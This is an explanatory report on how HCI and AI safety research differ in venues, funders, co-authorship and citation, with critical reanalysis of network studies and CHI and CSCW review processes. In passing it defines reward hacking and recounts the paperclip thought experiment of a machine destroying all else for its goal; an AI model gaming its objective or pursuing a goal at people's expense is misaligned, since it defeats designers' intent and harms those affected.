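# Venues, funders and publication cultures separating human-computer interaction and AI risk research

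## The two research communities and their institutions

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the academic field that studies and designs how people use computers. AI risk research, which most of its researchers call "AI safety", aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Both communities ask how AI systems can serve people and draw many of their members from computer science, but they rely on different venues, funders and kinds of proof. A third group, AI ethics research, studies fairness, accountability and the social harms of systems already in use. Writers often group it with one of the other two. Much of the quantitative evidence compares AI safety with AI ethics, so readers who take "ethics" to mean HCI will misread it.

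### Human-computer interaction

The Special Interest Group on Computer–Human Interaction (SIGCHI) is part of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. Its 1992 definition of human-computer interaction, given on the University of Glasgow's *What's HCI?* page, covers the "design, evaluation and implementation of interactive computer systems for human use" and the study of what happens around them. The field grew out of computer science, cognitive psychology, human factors engineering and graphic design from the mid-1970s, according to IEEE's *Human computer interaction*. Xu and Dainoff (2021), in *Enabling human-centered AI*, connect its rise to the personal computer, whose developers at first ignored ordinary users' needs.

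About 900 people attended the founding meeting in Gaithersburg, Maryland, in March 1982, according to ACM's *CHI Conference History*, and SIGCHI formed soon afterwards. Its CHI conference, which SIGCHI describes as the most prestigious in HCI, followed in Boston in 1983 with 58 papers on subjects such as command languages, user documentation and physical interface devices. Kumar, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *A Chronology of SIGCHI Conferences*, trace the CSCW conference, on computer-supported cooperative work, to a 1984 gathering on how computers could support groups. The first CSCW, in 1986, drew anthropologists and management researchers as well as specialists in distributed AI. HCI still has this mix of disciplines, and its members work in both companies and universities.

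*WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study of smartphone privacy that gives a fair idea of how human-computer interaction research bases design advice on the way people live with a device. Phone designers tend to assume that each phone has one user and that a lock screen protects that user's privacy. In countries such as India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the people around a woman may think it unacceptable for her to refuse to share her phone, in which case a lock gives her little privacy. Tools for deleting items and browsing privately may suit her better.

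### AI risk research

AI risk research began largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and many of today's prominent researchers credit his writing with bringing them into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the paperclip thought experiment, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips destroys everything else of value in the process. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at the University of California, Berkeley. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) write in *Studying People to Study AI* that AI safety and AI ethics were both substantially formalised in the mid-2010s, as organisations began to adopt AI systems.

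*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues posted in 2016, is a typical piece of early technical work. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, treat it as the paper that turned philosophical worries into an agenda. It sets out five problems:

- negative side effects, where a system damages things its objective leaves out;
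- reward hacking, where it scores well without doing what its designers wanted;
- scalable oversight, or how to supervise work that people cannot check in full;
- safe exploration, or how a system can try new actions without causing accidents;
- distributional shift, where it meets conditions unlike its training data.

All five concern the behaviour of the machine. A researcher can work on most of them for years without recruiting a single participant.

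AI risk researchers work in AI companies, nonprofit organisations, universities and policy bodies, or independently. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that many of them form an epistemic community, a group that shares values and accepted ways of producing knowledge. They trace its shared ideas to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They describe a community active in web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Their description fits the field's core better than its edges, since researchers can work on model robustness or AI governance without holding any of these convictions. Bo and colleagues note that the field has widened in response to its critics.

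### AI ethics research

AI ethics research has older roots in the study of technology and society, critical theory and applied ethics. Its two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both began in 2018. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) found that 69% of the papers FAccT published from 2018 to 2021 dealt with fairness. It classed 61% of the papers as science and engineering, 30% as humanities, social science or arts, and about a tenth as law.

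The field overlaps with HCI but gathers evidence differently. Septiandri and colleagues cite a count in which 2,768 of the 3,269 CHI papers from 2016 to 2020, or 85%, studied human subjects. Among 416 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022, they found 128 with data on people whose country they could establish, and 90 of those relied entirely on existing datasets. The CHI and FAccT counts are not directly comparable, because the FAccT count excludes papers that do not identify the participants' country. Applying the same filter to CHI leaves 1,076 papers, about a third of the total. At FAccT, 38 papers, or 9%, pass the filter and include data their authors collected. If the CHI authors mostly recruited their own participants, as is usual in HCI, the share at CHI is still more than three times as high.

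AI ethics and AI risk research explain failure differently. Roytburg and Miller write that a safety researcher would look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher would look at the social system that produced the data and put the model to use. The labels are also disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety, including work on bias and privacy. They concede that many people in the field use the term more narrowly, but think this has drawbacks because a field's boundary affects who reads whom and whom policymakers consult. Their proposal is about how people should use the term, but measuring the separation between existing groups requires following present usage, in which "AI safety" usually means the narrower field.

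### Why computer science publishes at conferences

Most sciences publish finished work in journals, but computer science relies more on archival conferences, which print peer-reviewed papers in permanent proceedings. An archival paper counts as a completed publication, and its authors may not publish it again elsewhere. *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road* (Bouma-Sims, 2021) found that conference papers made up 2.5 million of the 4.9 million entries in dblp, a bibliography of the field.

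In a 1999 memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, the Computing Research Association (CRA) explained to American universities why computer scientists preferred conferences to journals. A conference paper took about seven months to reach print, while a journal article took one to two years. Four or five reviewers read a conference paper, compared with two or three for a journal article, and the author presented the work to colleagues in person. The CRA acknowledged that conferences imposed tight page limits and left little time for polishing. It also noted that theorists often extended their conference papers for journals, while researchers who built and tested systems had less reason to do so.

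Speed only partly explains why computing came to favor conferences. Bouma-Sims drew on archival sources and interviews with eight professors who had earned their doctorates in the 1980s, and concluded that conferences had mattered from the start because the field was small and researchers in industry valued a talk at a national meeting above a journal publication. Journals later ran short of space as the number of papers grew. By the late 1980s reviewed proceedings circulated about as widely as journals did, so subfields that had settled on conferences had little reason to change. Eight interviews are thin evidence for the history of a discipline, but Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Journals*, also give industry a role, noting that companies support the leading conferences and use them to review a year's results in a few days. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025), in *Unique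 Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, still call peer-reviewed conferences computing's primary venue and mention acceptance rates below 20%.

Halpern and Parkes (2011), in *Journals for Certification, Conferences for Rapid Dissemination*, distinguish two functions of publication, certifying that a paper has met some standard and spreading its result. Computing conferences do both. HCI and machine learning, the parent field of most technical AI risk research, both inherited this arrangement. A preference for conferences therefore cannot explain the distance between the HCI and AI risk communities, which differ more in what they use besides conferences.

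### Workshops, preprints, forums and funders

A non-archival workshop is a small meeting attached to a conference. Review is light, and authors can still publish the paper elsewhere. Workshop and conference papers are easy to confuse on a CV. Tapolcai and colleagues had to remove workshop and poster papers by hand because many authors listed them as main conference papers. Archival status can also vary within one event. Of the 224 FAccT papers that Laufer and colleagues downloaded, 186 were full articles and the rest were non-archival abstracts.

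Preprint servers, of which arXiv is the main one in computing, let authors post papers before peer review or without it. Roytburg and Miller left arXiv out of their study partly because many preprints later become conference papers, so they would have counted the same work twice. Web forums have even fewer requirements for posting. Researchers on LessWrong, a site that grew out of the rationalist community, post results and argue about them in the comments. Its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, restricts membership to people who have earned the trust of existing members. In Halpern and Parkes's terms, preprints and forum posts spread a result quickly but leave its certification to others.

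Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) assembled papers on AI ethics and AI safety for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. For AI ethics, they took the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES. No peer-reviewed conference was devoted exclusively to AI safety, so they extended an existing collection with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Safety researchers do publish at the large machine learning conferences, alongside other research.

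Funding comes mainly from public science agencies, philanthropic funders and industry labs. Public science agencies award government grants, usually after other scientists have reviewed the proposals. The US National Science Foundation asks about a project's "intellectual merit" and its "broader impacts" on society. Philanthropic funders give private money according to their own priorities. The most prominent in AI risk research is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which supports nonprofits, universities and individual researchers. It is also the main funder of Transformer, the outlet cited above. Industry labs are research groups inside companies, which pay the salaries and can decide what their staff may publish. OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ many AI risk researchers, and HCI has its own long-standing industry labs, such as Microsoft Research.

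### Hard cases

Suppose a FAccT paper tests a new fairness method on COMPAS, a widely used dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending. The paper belongs to AI ethics but, judged by its method, falls outside HCI because it does not collect data directly from people, as human-subjects research does. Bo and colleagues likewise told their survey respondents that work with existing datasets did not count as human-subjects research. *WEIRD FAccTs* is also a FAccT paper without an experiment on people, but it belongs to both fields. Its authors, who worked at the industry lab Nokia Bell Labs, named HCI among their backgrounds and filed the paper under HCI in ACM's subject index.

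Reward learning raises the opposite difficulty, since a study may involve many people without producing findings about them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers from a language model and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the predictor. Bo and colleagues observe that the raters supply a training signal and are not the subject of the research. If a researcher used the same ratings to find out whether people prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, the work would become human research, because its conclusion would be about the raters rather than the model.

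Some oversight experiments can be read as both AI risk research and human-computer interaction (HCI) research. In sandwiching, a design Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe, researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than its supervisor but less capable than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good behaviour from the model, and the expert judges the result. Bo and colleagues regard the participants in scalable oversight research as parts of an evaluation pipeline. An HCI researcher could reasonably read the same experiment as a study of what people can do with an unreliable assistant.

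Classifying papers by community is safer than classifying people, because a researcher's employer does not settle which community they belong to. A company team might publish a user study at CHI and a paper on model oversight at a machine learning workshop. Some individuals also hold two posts. Kasirzadeh, for example, lists both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind as affiliations, and Amato and colleagues treat such dual appointments as an ordinary part of computing research. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers by safety and ethics keywords and found that 9.5% mixed the two. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% were classed as mixed, partly because a single keyword from the other list was enough to move an author out of a "pure" category.

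### What "institutional distance" means

Two research communities can differ in where they publish, who funds them, what standards of evidence they apply, and which achievements get researchers trained, hired and promoted. Each of these four differences can vary separately.

Researchers who attend the same conference can still hold different standards. Bo and colleagues recruited most of their 93 survey respondents through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings technical, social and policy researchers together, yet the technical researchers among them still tended to value human research less. Researchers with the same funder can also face different career requirements. A professor who studies AI alignment may depend on philanthropic grants but, like a colleague in HCI, need conference papers for tenure. A nonprofit researcher with a grant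 from the same donor may never face a tenure committee and can post results on a forum as soon as they are ready.

The difference in institutions does not by itself show that institutions caused the separation, which may have come first. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". People whom universities did not take seriously had good reason to build their own forums and find their own donors. The subject matter may also explain both the separation and the difference in institutions. Someone who worries chiefly about machines that do not yet exist cannot interview their users, and the same worry may influence whom they work with, who funds them and where they publish.

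Institutions could keep the two communities apart even if something else first divided them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Researchers who agree will post their work online, where colleagues who read only conference proceedings may miss it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh judged that their analysis of published papers could not assess these institutional and incentive divides, and that doing so would require sociological and anthropological fieldwork. The best evidence would come from cases in which a venue or funding source changed while the researchers and their topics stayed the same.

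## How far apart the communities are in co-authorship and citation

Researchers have measured the distance between AI safety and AI ethics by examining co-authorship and whether papers in one field discuss the other. Both kinds of evidence point to a separation, though probably a smaller one than the most quoted figures suggest. Neither covers the main HCI conferences. No published study appears to count citations between HCI venues and AI risk research, so evidence of how far apart those two communities are is indirect.

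### Homophily and chance

A co-authorship network has a point for each researcher and a link between any two who have written a paper together. Its homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. A score of 100% means that nobody has written a paper with someone from another group. Lower scores are harder to interpret, because some links would fall within groups even if researchers chose their co-authors at random.

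Ten researchers make 45 possible pairs. If five work on safety and five on ethics, each group contains ten pairs, so 20 of the 45, or 44%, are same-group pairs. If nine work on safety and one on ethics, 36 of the 45, or 80%, are same-group pairs. A homophily of 80% would therefore be strong evidence of separation if the groups were equal in size, but no evidence if they were split nine to one.

A null model provides a baseline for comparison by randomising part of the network. Label shuffling keeps every link in place and reassigns the group labels at random. Degree-preserving rewiring keeps the labels and each person's number of links, but reconnects the links at random. An analyst repeats the procedure many times and compares the real score with the random ones. The size of the difference matters as well as its statistical significance, because even a small departure from chance can be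 significant in a network with thousands of links.

### The safety and ethics network

Roytburg and Miller posted the largest co-authorship study of the two fields in December 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. They began with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve venues. Four of the venues cover machine learning and AI generally, five cover natural language processing, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML (secure and trustworthy machine learning).

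To find the relevant papers, they drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and kept any paper that matched at least one. In a test on 225 papers with known labels, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false positive rates were 41% and 56%. They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check the titles and abstracts of the nearly 12,000 remaining papers for whether safety or ethics was the main topic. This left a sample of 6,442 papers.

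Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with 109 and 113 of them, respectively. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two checkers, but that figure is 111 agreements divided by 120. A true kappa would be lower because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The filter still looks reasonably accurate.

The keywords also determined each paper's label. A paper's score is the share of its keyword matches that are on the safety list, so 1 means "pure" safety, 0 means "pure" ethics and anything between is mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. Some safety keywords, such as "testing" and "validation", are very general, so an ethics paper can become mixed by mentioning how its authors validated a method. Terms close to HCI, such as "value-sensitive design" and "participatory AI", are on the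 ethics list.

The ethics side of this network represents HCI poorly. It includes no papers from CHI or CSCW. FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 papers, so at least 1,610 of the pure ethics papers (54%) came from the other ten venues, nearly all of which cover general machine learning or language processing. The sample also leaves out preprints and non-archival workshops, where many AI risk researchers publish.

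### What the 83.1% score measures

Roytburg and Miller excluded everyone with only one paper in the sample, which left a network of 4,564 authors with a homophily of 83.1%. Among links involving a safety author, 73.5% were to another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. Roytburg and Miller take the overall score to mean that more than four in five collaborations join authors who focus exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

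Their definitions rule out that interpretation. A pure safety author has written only pure safety papers, and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers. The two can never have co-written a paper, because it would make at least one of them a mixed author. A network of only pure authors would therefore have a homophily of 100% by definition. Every link between the two sides must involve a mixed author, and mixed authors are 51% of the network.

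Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they classified the mixed authors, but the method can be inferred from their percentages. Suppose that every author, mixed or not, belongs to one of two sides. If 73.5% of the links touching safety authors stay on that side, there are 0.735 ÷ 0.265, or 2.77, safety–safety links for every link that crosses. The same calculation gives 2.14 ethics–ethics links. The overall homophily is then (2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1), or 83.1%. The formula also reproduces the overall scores they report after removing 100, 200, 300 and 400 authors. They therefore almost certainly assigned each mixed author to the side that the author's keywords favoured. The 83.1% is thus the share of co-authorship links between people who lean the same way, many of whom have written on both subjects.

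The paper gives significance levels for this score but not the value expected by chance, which can be estimated from the same ratios. Safety authors hold about 55% of all link ends and ethics authors about 45%, so random rewiring would produce a homophily of roughly 0.55² + 0.45², or 51%. The real score is 32 percentage points higher.

Part of that gap comes from how authors are labelled. An author's label depends on all their papers, including the joint paper that created the link, so co-authors tend to receive the same label. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Two researchers have written three papers each, including one together, and each takes the label of the majority of their papers. If the joint paper was about safety, each has a three-in-four chance of a safety label. Their labels match with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%, although neither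 researcher has any preference. With five papers each, the figure falls to 57%.

Neither null model corrects for this, because both hold the authors' labels fixed. A fairer model would shuffle topics among the papers and then recalculate every author's label. Roytburg and Miller have released their code and filtered data, so others could run this test. Until someone does, the excess over chance is best regarded as real but smaller than 32 points.

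Papers with many authors also have a disproportionate effect on the score. A paper with three authors creates three links and one with twenty creates 190, so the 83.1% figure is a share of links rather than of joint projects. Roytburg and Miller built a second network of papers, linking any two that shared an author. Its homophily was lower, at 71.2%, and only 46.5% of the links from safety papers led to other safety papers. More than half led to the ethics side, which is consistent with many people writing about both subjects.

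### Longer paths between researchers

Two researchers who have never worked together may share a co-author, which puts them two hops apart. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were within five hops of each other. Shuffling the labels raised the figure to 21.5%, so about a fifth of the expected connections were missing.

Within five hops, 23.6% of pairs of safety authors were connected, compared with only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. An ethics author was slightly more likely to be connected to a randomly chosen safety author than to another ethics author. Ethics researchers appear to be poorly connected to each other as well as to safety researchers, perhaps because their field draws on so many disciplines.

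The separation is clearest at short range. Within three hops, 1.8% of cross-field pairs were connected, compared with 4.1% of safety pairs and 2.3% of ethics pairs. Within seven hops, the cross-field figure was 33.8% and the average for the two fields was 34.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Short range probably matters more in practice, since a researcher is more likely to hear about work from a co-author's co-author than from someone seven hops away.

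### Whether a few authors hold the fields together

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile because it runs through a few bridge authors. They found that 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors passed through the 1% of people with the most co-authors. They then removed the best-connected authors and repeated the calculation.

| Group and number of authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
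|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top 1%, none removed | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 1%, 50 removed | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| Top 1%, 100 removed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top 5%, none removed | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, 100 removed | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5%, 200 removed | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Most of the concentration arises because a few people with very many co-authors lie on most of the short paths between any two sets of researchers in this network. When the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths between the two groups. The division between the fields adds about five percentage points.

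The fall to zero is even weaker evidence. The top 1% of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, so removing the 100 best-connected authors probably removes everyone whose share is being measured. The share is also zero under both null models. Roytburg and Miller write that connectivity falls much faster in the real network than in the null models, but their results for the top 5% do not show this. Removing 200 authors reduced that group's share by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links.

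Stronger evidence is that removing 400 authors raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%. The share of links that cross between the fields fell by almost half, so well-connected authors account for many of the crossings. But 400 authors are 9% of the network, which is more than a handful. A direct test of fragility would count how many safety–ethics pairs are still connected by a path after each removal and compare the loss with that among pairs within a field.

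### Whether papers discuss the other field

Researchers may read work by people they have never written with, and co-authorship data cannot show this. To study it, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what papers say about the other field. Of their 3,555 papers, 1,775 are on AI ethics (942 from FAccT and 833 from AIES) and 1,780 are on AI safety. They left out 19 papers whose full text they could not obtain and had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each of the rest from 1 to 4 on two scales.

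The first scale measures engagement with the other field's positions. A paper scores 1 if it never addresses the other field, 2 if it mentions it in passing, 3 if the other field's positions are a major theme, and 4 if they are the central topic. The second scale measures integration. A paper scores 1 if it stays within its own field's framing or treats the other field only as an opponent, 2 if topics or techniques from both fields appear incidentally, 3 if it argues that the two fields' concerns are connected, and 4 if it builds a joint framework or method. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores on the two scales give four modes of engagement.

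| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Of the papers, 95.4% were classed as disengagement. The other 163 differed by field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, for example by arguing that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to be classed as coexistence, which means connecting the two sets of concerns without discussing the other field's arguments. A typical bridging paper applies a safety method, such as training a model to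 predict human preferences, to an ethical question, such as whose values the system should follow.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot show whether a lack of engagement is deliberate. Someone proving a theorem about a fairness measure may have no reason to discuss runaway AI. The safety collection also extends well beyond AI risk research in the usual sense, with papers on noisy training labels and on robots that handle objects without dangerous contact. Such papers would count as disengaged even if relations between the fields were excellent.

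The model's instructions also define engagement strictly. Sharing a topic or method with the other field does not count, so an ethics paper about reinforcement learning from human feedback scores 1 unless it discusses AI safety as a field. Although 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers refer to the other field, most of those are still classed as disengaged. The 95.4% is therefore a better measure of how rarely papers take up the debate between the fields than of how often researchers use each other's work. It also lacks a baseline, such as how often papers in two neighbouring fields with no history of conflict discuss each other.

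Using a language model as judge adds some uncertainty. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 chosen at random from the rest. Their agreement with the model was modest, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. This raised the kappas to 0.68 and 0.62, but their revised scores were no longer independent of the model's.

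The check on disengaged papers was also weak. If the model had wrongly labelled 3% of them as disengaged, that would be about 100 papers, and a random sample of 100 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. The three rare modes could plausibly be more than 50% larger than counted. Even then, over 90% of the papers would remain disengaged, so the broad result is much more reliable than the exact counts.

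The rare papers are concentrated in a few subjects. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and human preferences, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the bridging or confrontational papers deals with making models robust to attack, which is the subject of 20% of the disengaged papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the titles and abstracts of the two fields have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. They caution that AI writing tools, which make prose more uniform, may explain some of the recent convergence.

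### Co-authorship inside AI safety

A third network shows how the AI safety community is organised. A group of social science doctoral students built it from 200 AI safety papers published between 2015 and 2025, starting with landmark papers and adding others from reading lists, web forums and searches for prominent researchers. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students gave each link less weight the more authors a paper had, so that papers with long author lists would not dominate the network.

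More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the authors who most often lay on the shortest paths between others. Most of them had moved between sectors in mid-career. The large AI companies produced the most papers per institution but were less central than the leading universities.

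The students measure mixing between types of institution with an assortativity score, where 0 means no more clustering than chance and 1 means complete separation. Their score of 0.087 suggests that universities, companies and nonprofits work together nearly as often as chance would predict. On the same scale, the division between safety and ethics in Roytburg and Miller's author network scores about 0.66, before any correction for how the labels work. The two networks differ too much for a close comparison, but research subject seems to divide people more than type of employer does.

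The sample is small and favours work the field already considers important. A reader of the students' draft pointed out that one fellowship programme had contributed to about 185 papers, and suggested that universities may look central partly because such programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. The students replied that fellows might also list their graduate school as their affiliation. The network includes no comparison group from HCI or AI ethics, so it cannot show how far AI safety is from either.

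### Citations and the missing HCI venues

Citations could show whether one community uses the other's work without collaborating on papers. Roytburg and Miller did not use them because citations are noisy, run in one direction and are an imperfect sign of how the citing author received the work. They acknowledge that their results show social and institutional separation and do not rule out an exchange of ideas. At least one later paper overlooks this distinction. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) credits them with finding high "citation homophily" and uses this to argue that conferences should divide alignment into subareas with separate pools of reviewers.

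Citations between venues can be counted. *15 Years of Augmented Human(s) Research* (2026) does this for a small HCI conference on technologies that extend human abilities. CHI papers cited the conference's work 812 times, 12% of the citations it received from outside. The conference's papers cited CHI 1,582 times, 15% of their references. They also cited some computer graphics venues that did not cite them back, which a co-authorship network could not have shown. A similar count for CHI and AI risk research would need an agreed list of AI risk papers, including preprints and forum posts that citation databases may cover poorly.

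The closest evidence for HCI as a whole is *HCI Papers Cite HCI Papers, Increasingly So* (Chen, 2023), a study of citations to papers published between 2010 and 2020 at CHI, CSCW and UIST, a conference on interface technology. At all three conferences, newer papers received a smaller share of their citations from outside a set of about 40 core HCI venues. Older papers have had more time to attract outside readers, but the decline remained when Chen counted only the citations each paper received in its first five years.

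Chen offers two explanations for the falling share of citations from outside HCI that do not assume other fields lost interest. HCI venues may have grown faster than other venues, which would lower the outside share even if outside citations increased. They may also have become more interdisciplinary, so that a citation from within HCI now comes from a wider range of researchers. His data cannot isolate AI risk research, because a citation from an alignment paper counts the same as one from a medical journal. The sample also does not include papers published after 2020, when language models became a major subject in HCI.

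Like HCI, natural language processing, the field that supplied a third of Roytburg and Miller's sample, has turned inward. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) analyses about 77,000 papers from the field. Its index of how widely a field's citations range across other disciplines fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, the lowest value for natural language processing. Most other fields showed no such decline. Habits on both sides that have nothing to do with AI risk may therefore explain part of any gap between HCI and the technical fields nearest to AI risk research.

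Some studies sample HCI and AI venues together. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) compares 164 papers from two ethics conferences (AIES and FAccT) and two HCI conferences (CHI and CSCW). The ethics conferences published more on governance and fairness, while the HCI conferences covered a broader range of topics, including explainability and human flourishing.

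*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) comes nearest to covering both communities. The review began with 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024, mainly from four HCI conferences (CHI, CSCW, UIST and IUI, which covers intelligent user interfaces) and from leading machine learning and language-processing venues. Keyword filtering reduced these to 2,136, and reading them against set criteria left 411. The review classifies these papers by subject and method but does not trace who cites whom. It also excludes work on adversarial attacks and studies with no interaction between people and AI, which leaves out much AI risk research.

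The review does compare how the two sides collect information about human values. Machine learning and language-processing researchers mostly ask people to rate or rank a model's answers, a format that HCI researchers seldom study. HCI researchers also use sketches, location data and other signals that model developers rarely use. Shen and colleagues treat this difference as a missed opportunity. It may also reflect different needs, because training a model takes large numbers of simple, comparable judgements, whereas a designer can learn a lot from a few detailed ones.

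## Publishing in HCI and AI ethics through CHI, CSCW and FAccT

The HCI conferences CHI and CSCW and the AI ethics conference FAccT all use anonymous peer review. All three also let authors revise a promising paper before the final decision, a practice FAccT adopted in 2026. They differ in how long review takes and which disciplines the reviewers come from.

### A paper's route through CHI

SIGCHI's *CHI 2027* lists the conference for May 10–14, 2027, in Pittsburgh, and papers were due by September 10, 2026. CHI's *Papers* encourages 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the organisers reject anything over 12,000 unless the authors can justify the length. For each submission, authors must also commit to writing four reviews of other people's papers.

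Until 2026, authors also chose a subcommittee. CHI 2026 had eighteen, and *Selecting a Subcommittee* told authors to name up to two whose members would best appreciate their main contribution. The nurse study could have gone to Health or to Understanding People, which had separate panels for qualitative, quantitative and mixed research. The choice mattered because subcommittees had developed different reviewing cultures, as Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding the Right Reviewers*. For 2027, the organisers match papers to reviewers by descriptors instead. Under the scheme Cox and colleagues proposed, the team would describe the nurse study by its domain (health), method (qualitative research), participants (healthcare workers) and contribution (an empirical finding).

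The paper must then pass two rounds of screening, according to CHI's *Papers Review Process* for 2027. In the first, software flags papers for desk rejection (rejection without outside review), and the chairs check them. Grounds for rejection include unfinished text, visible author names and a lack of context in the HCI literature. In the second, called assisted desk rejection, software assesses how well a paper's evidence, argument or design work supports its claims. An associate chair, who manages the paper's review, reads the doubtful cases and can reject them if two senior chairs agree. CHI (2025) introduced this step because its organisers feared that overloaded reviewers would otherwise write rushed or superficial assessments.

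If the nurse study passes, the associate chair recruits outside reviewers, and software suggests three candidates from among authors who owe reviews. Each reviewer recommends acceptance with minor revisions, revision and resubmission, rejection, or one of two options in between. The paper goes forward only if most of the outside reviewers favour it. This is stricter than the rule in CHI's *Papers Review Process* for 2026, under which one associate chair's support for revision was enough.

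Authors received their reviews on November 5, and those invited to revise had until December 3. The same reviewers read the new version, and the final decision is due on December 17. Four weeks is enough time to clarify an argument or reanalyse interviews, but according to CHI's *Guide to a Successful Submission*, it is not enough for another extensive evaluation or a complete rewrite. Reviewers who think the nurse study needs data from a second hospital should therefore reject it.

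Accepted papers appear in the ACM Digital Library. At least one author must register for the conference, but authors can supply a video instead of traveling. Authors whose institution has no open-access agreement with ACM pay $500 or $750, depending on membership, unless they obtain a waiver. The fee could affect independent researchers and small nonprofits, which are more common in AI risk research than in HCI.

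CHI 2026, the latest conference with complete results, received 6,730 submissions, more than twice the 3,182 of 2023 (Mayer, Freeman and Zaga 2025, *Insights Into the Papers Track First Round Outcomes*). The organisers invited 2,603 of them to revise. They conditionally accepted 1,705, or 25.3% of all submissions (Mayer and Freeman 2026, *Insights into the Papers Track Post-PC Meeting Outcomes*).

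Acceptance rates at CHI ranged from 15.8% in Computational Interaction to 33.6% in Critical Computing, which also covers sustainability and social justice. Computational Interaction had the highest desk rejection rate, so the gap partly reflects papers rejected before outside review. CHI accepted 11.2% of papers under 5,000 words, which it says it welcomes, compared with 26.7% of papers of standard length.

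### CSCW's journal model

CSCW began moving its papers to a journal, the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*, with a call for the journal's first volume in 2017. It has tried to fit journal rules, which require a revision period of at least eight weeks, into a conference schedule. For its 2026 meeting, authors submitted papers in May 2025. Two committee members read each paper that passed an initial check and either rejected it or gave the authors four weeks to fix the main problems. Two outside reviewers saw the paper only after this revision. Papers that needed another major revision went back to the same reviewers in January 2026.

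This order spares outside reviewers from reading papers with obvious flaws, but it takes longer. CSCW (2026) received 637 complete submissions and rejected 311, almost half, before outside review. It accepted 42 papers after the first outside reviews and 152 after the second, most of them in March and April 2026. Their authors could present them in Salt Lake City that October, about seventeen months after submitting.

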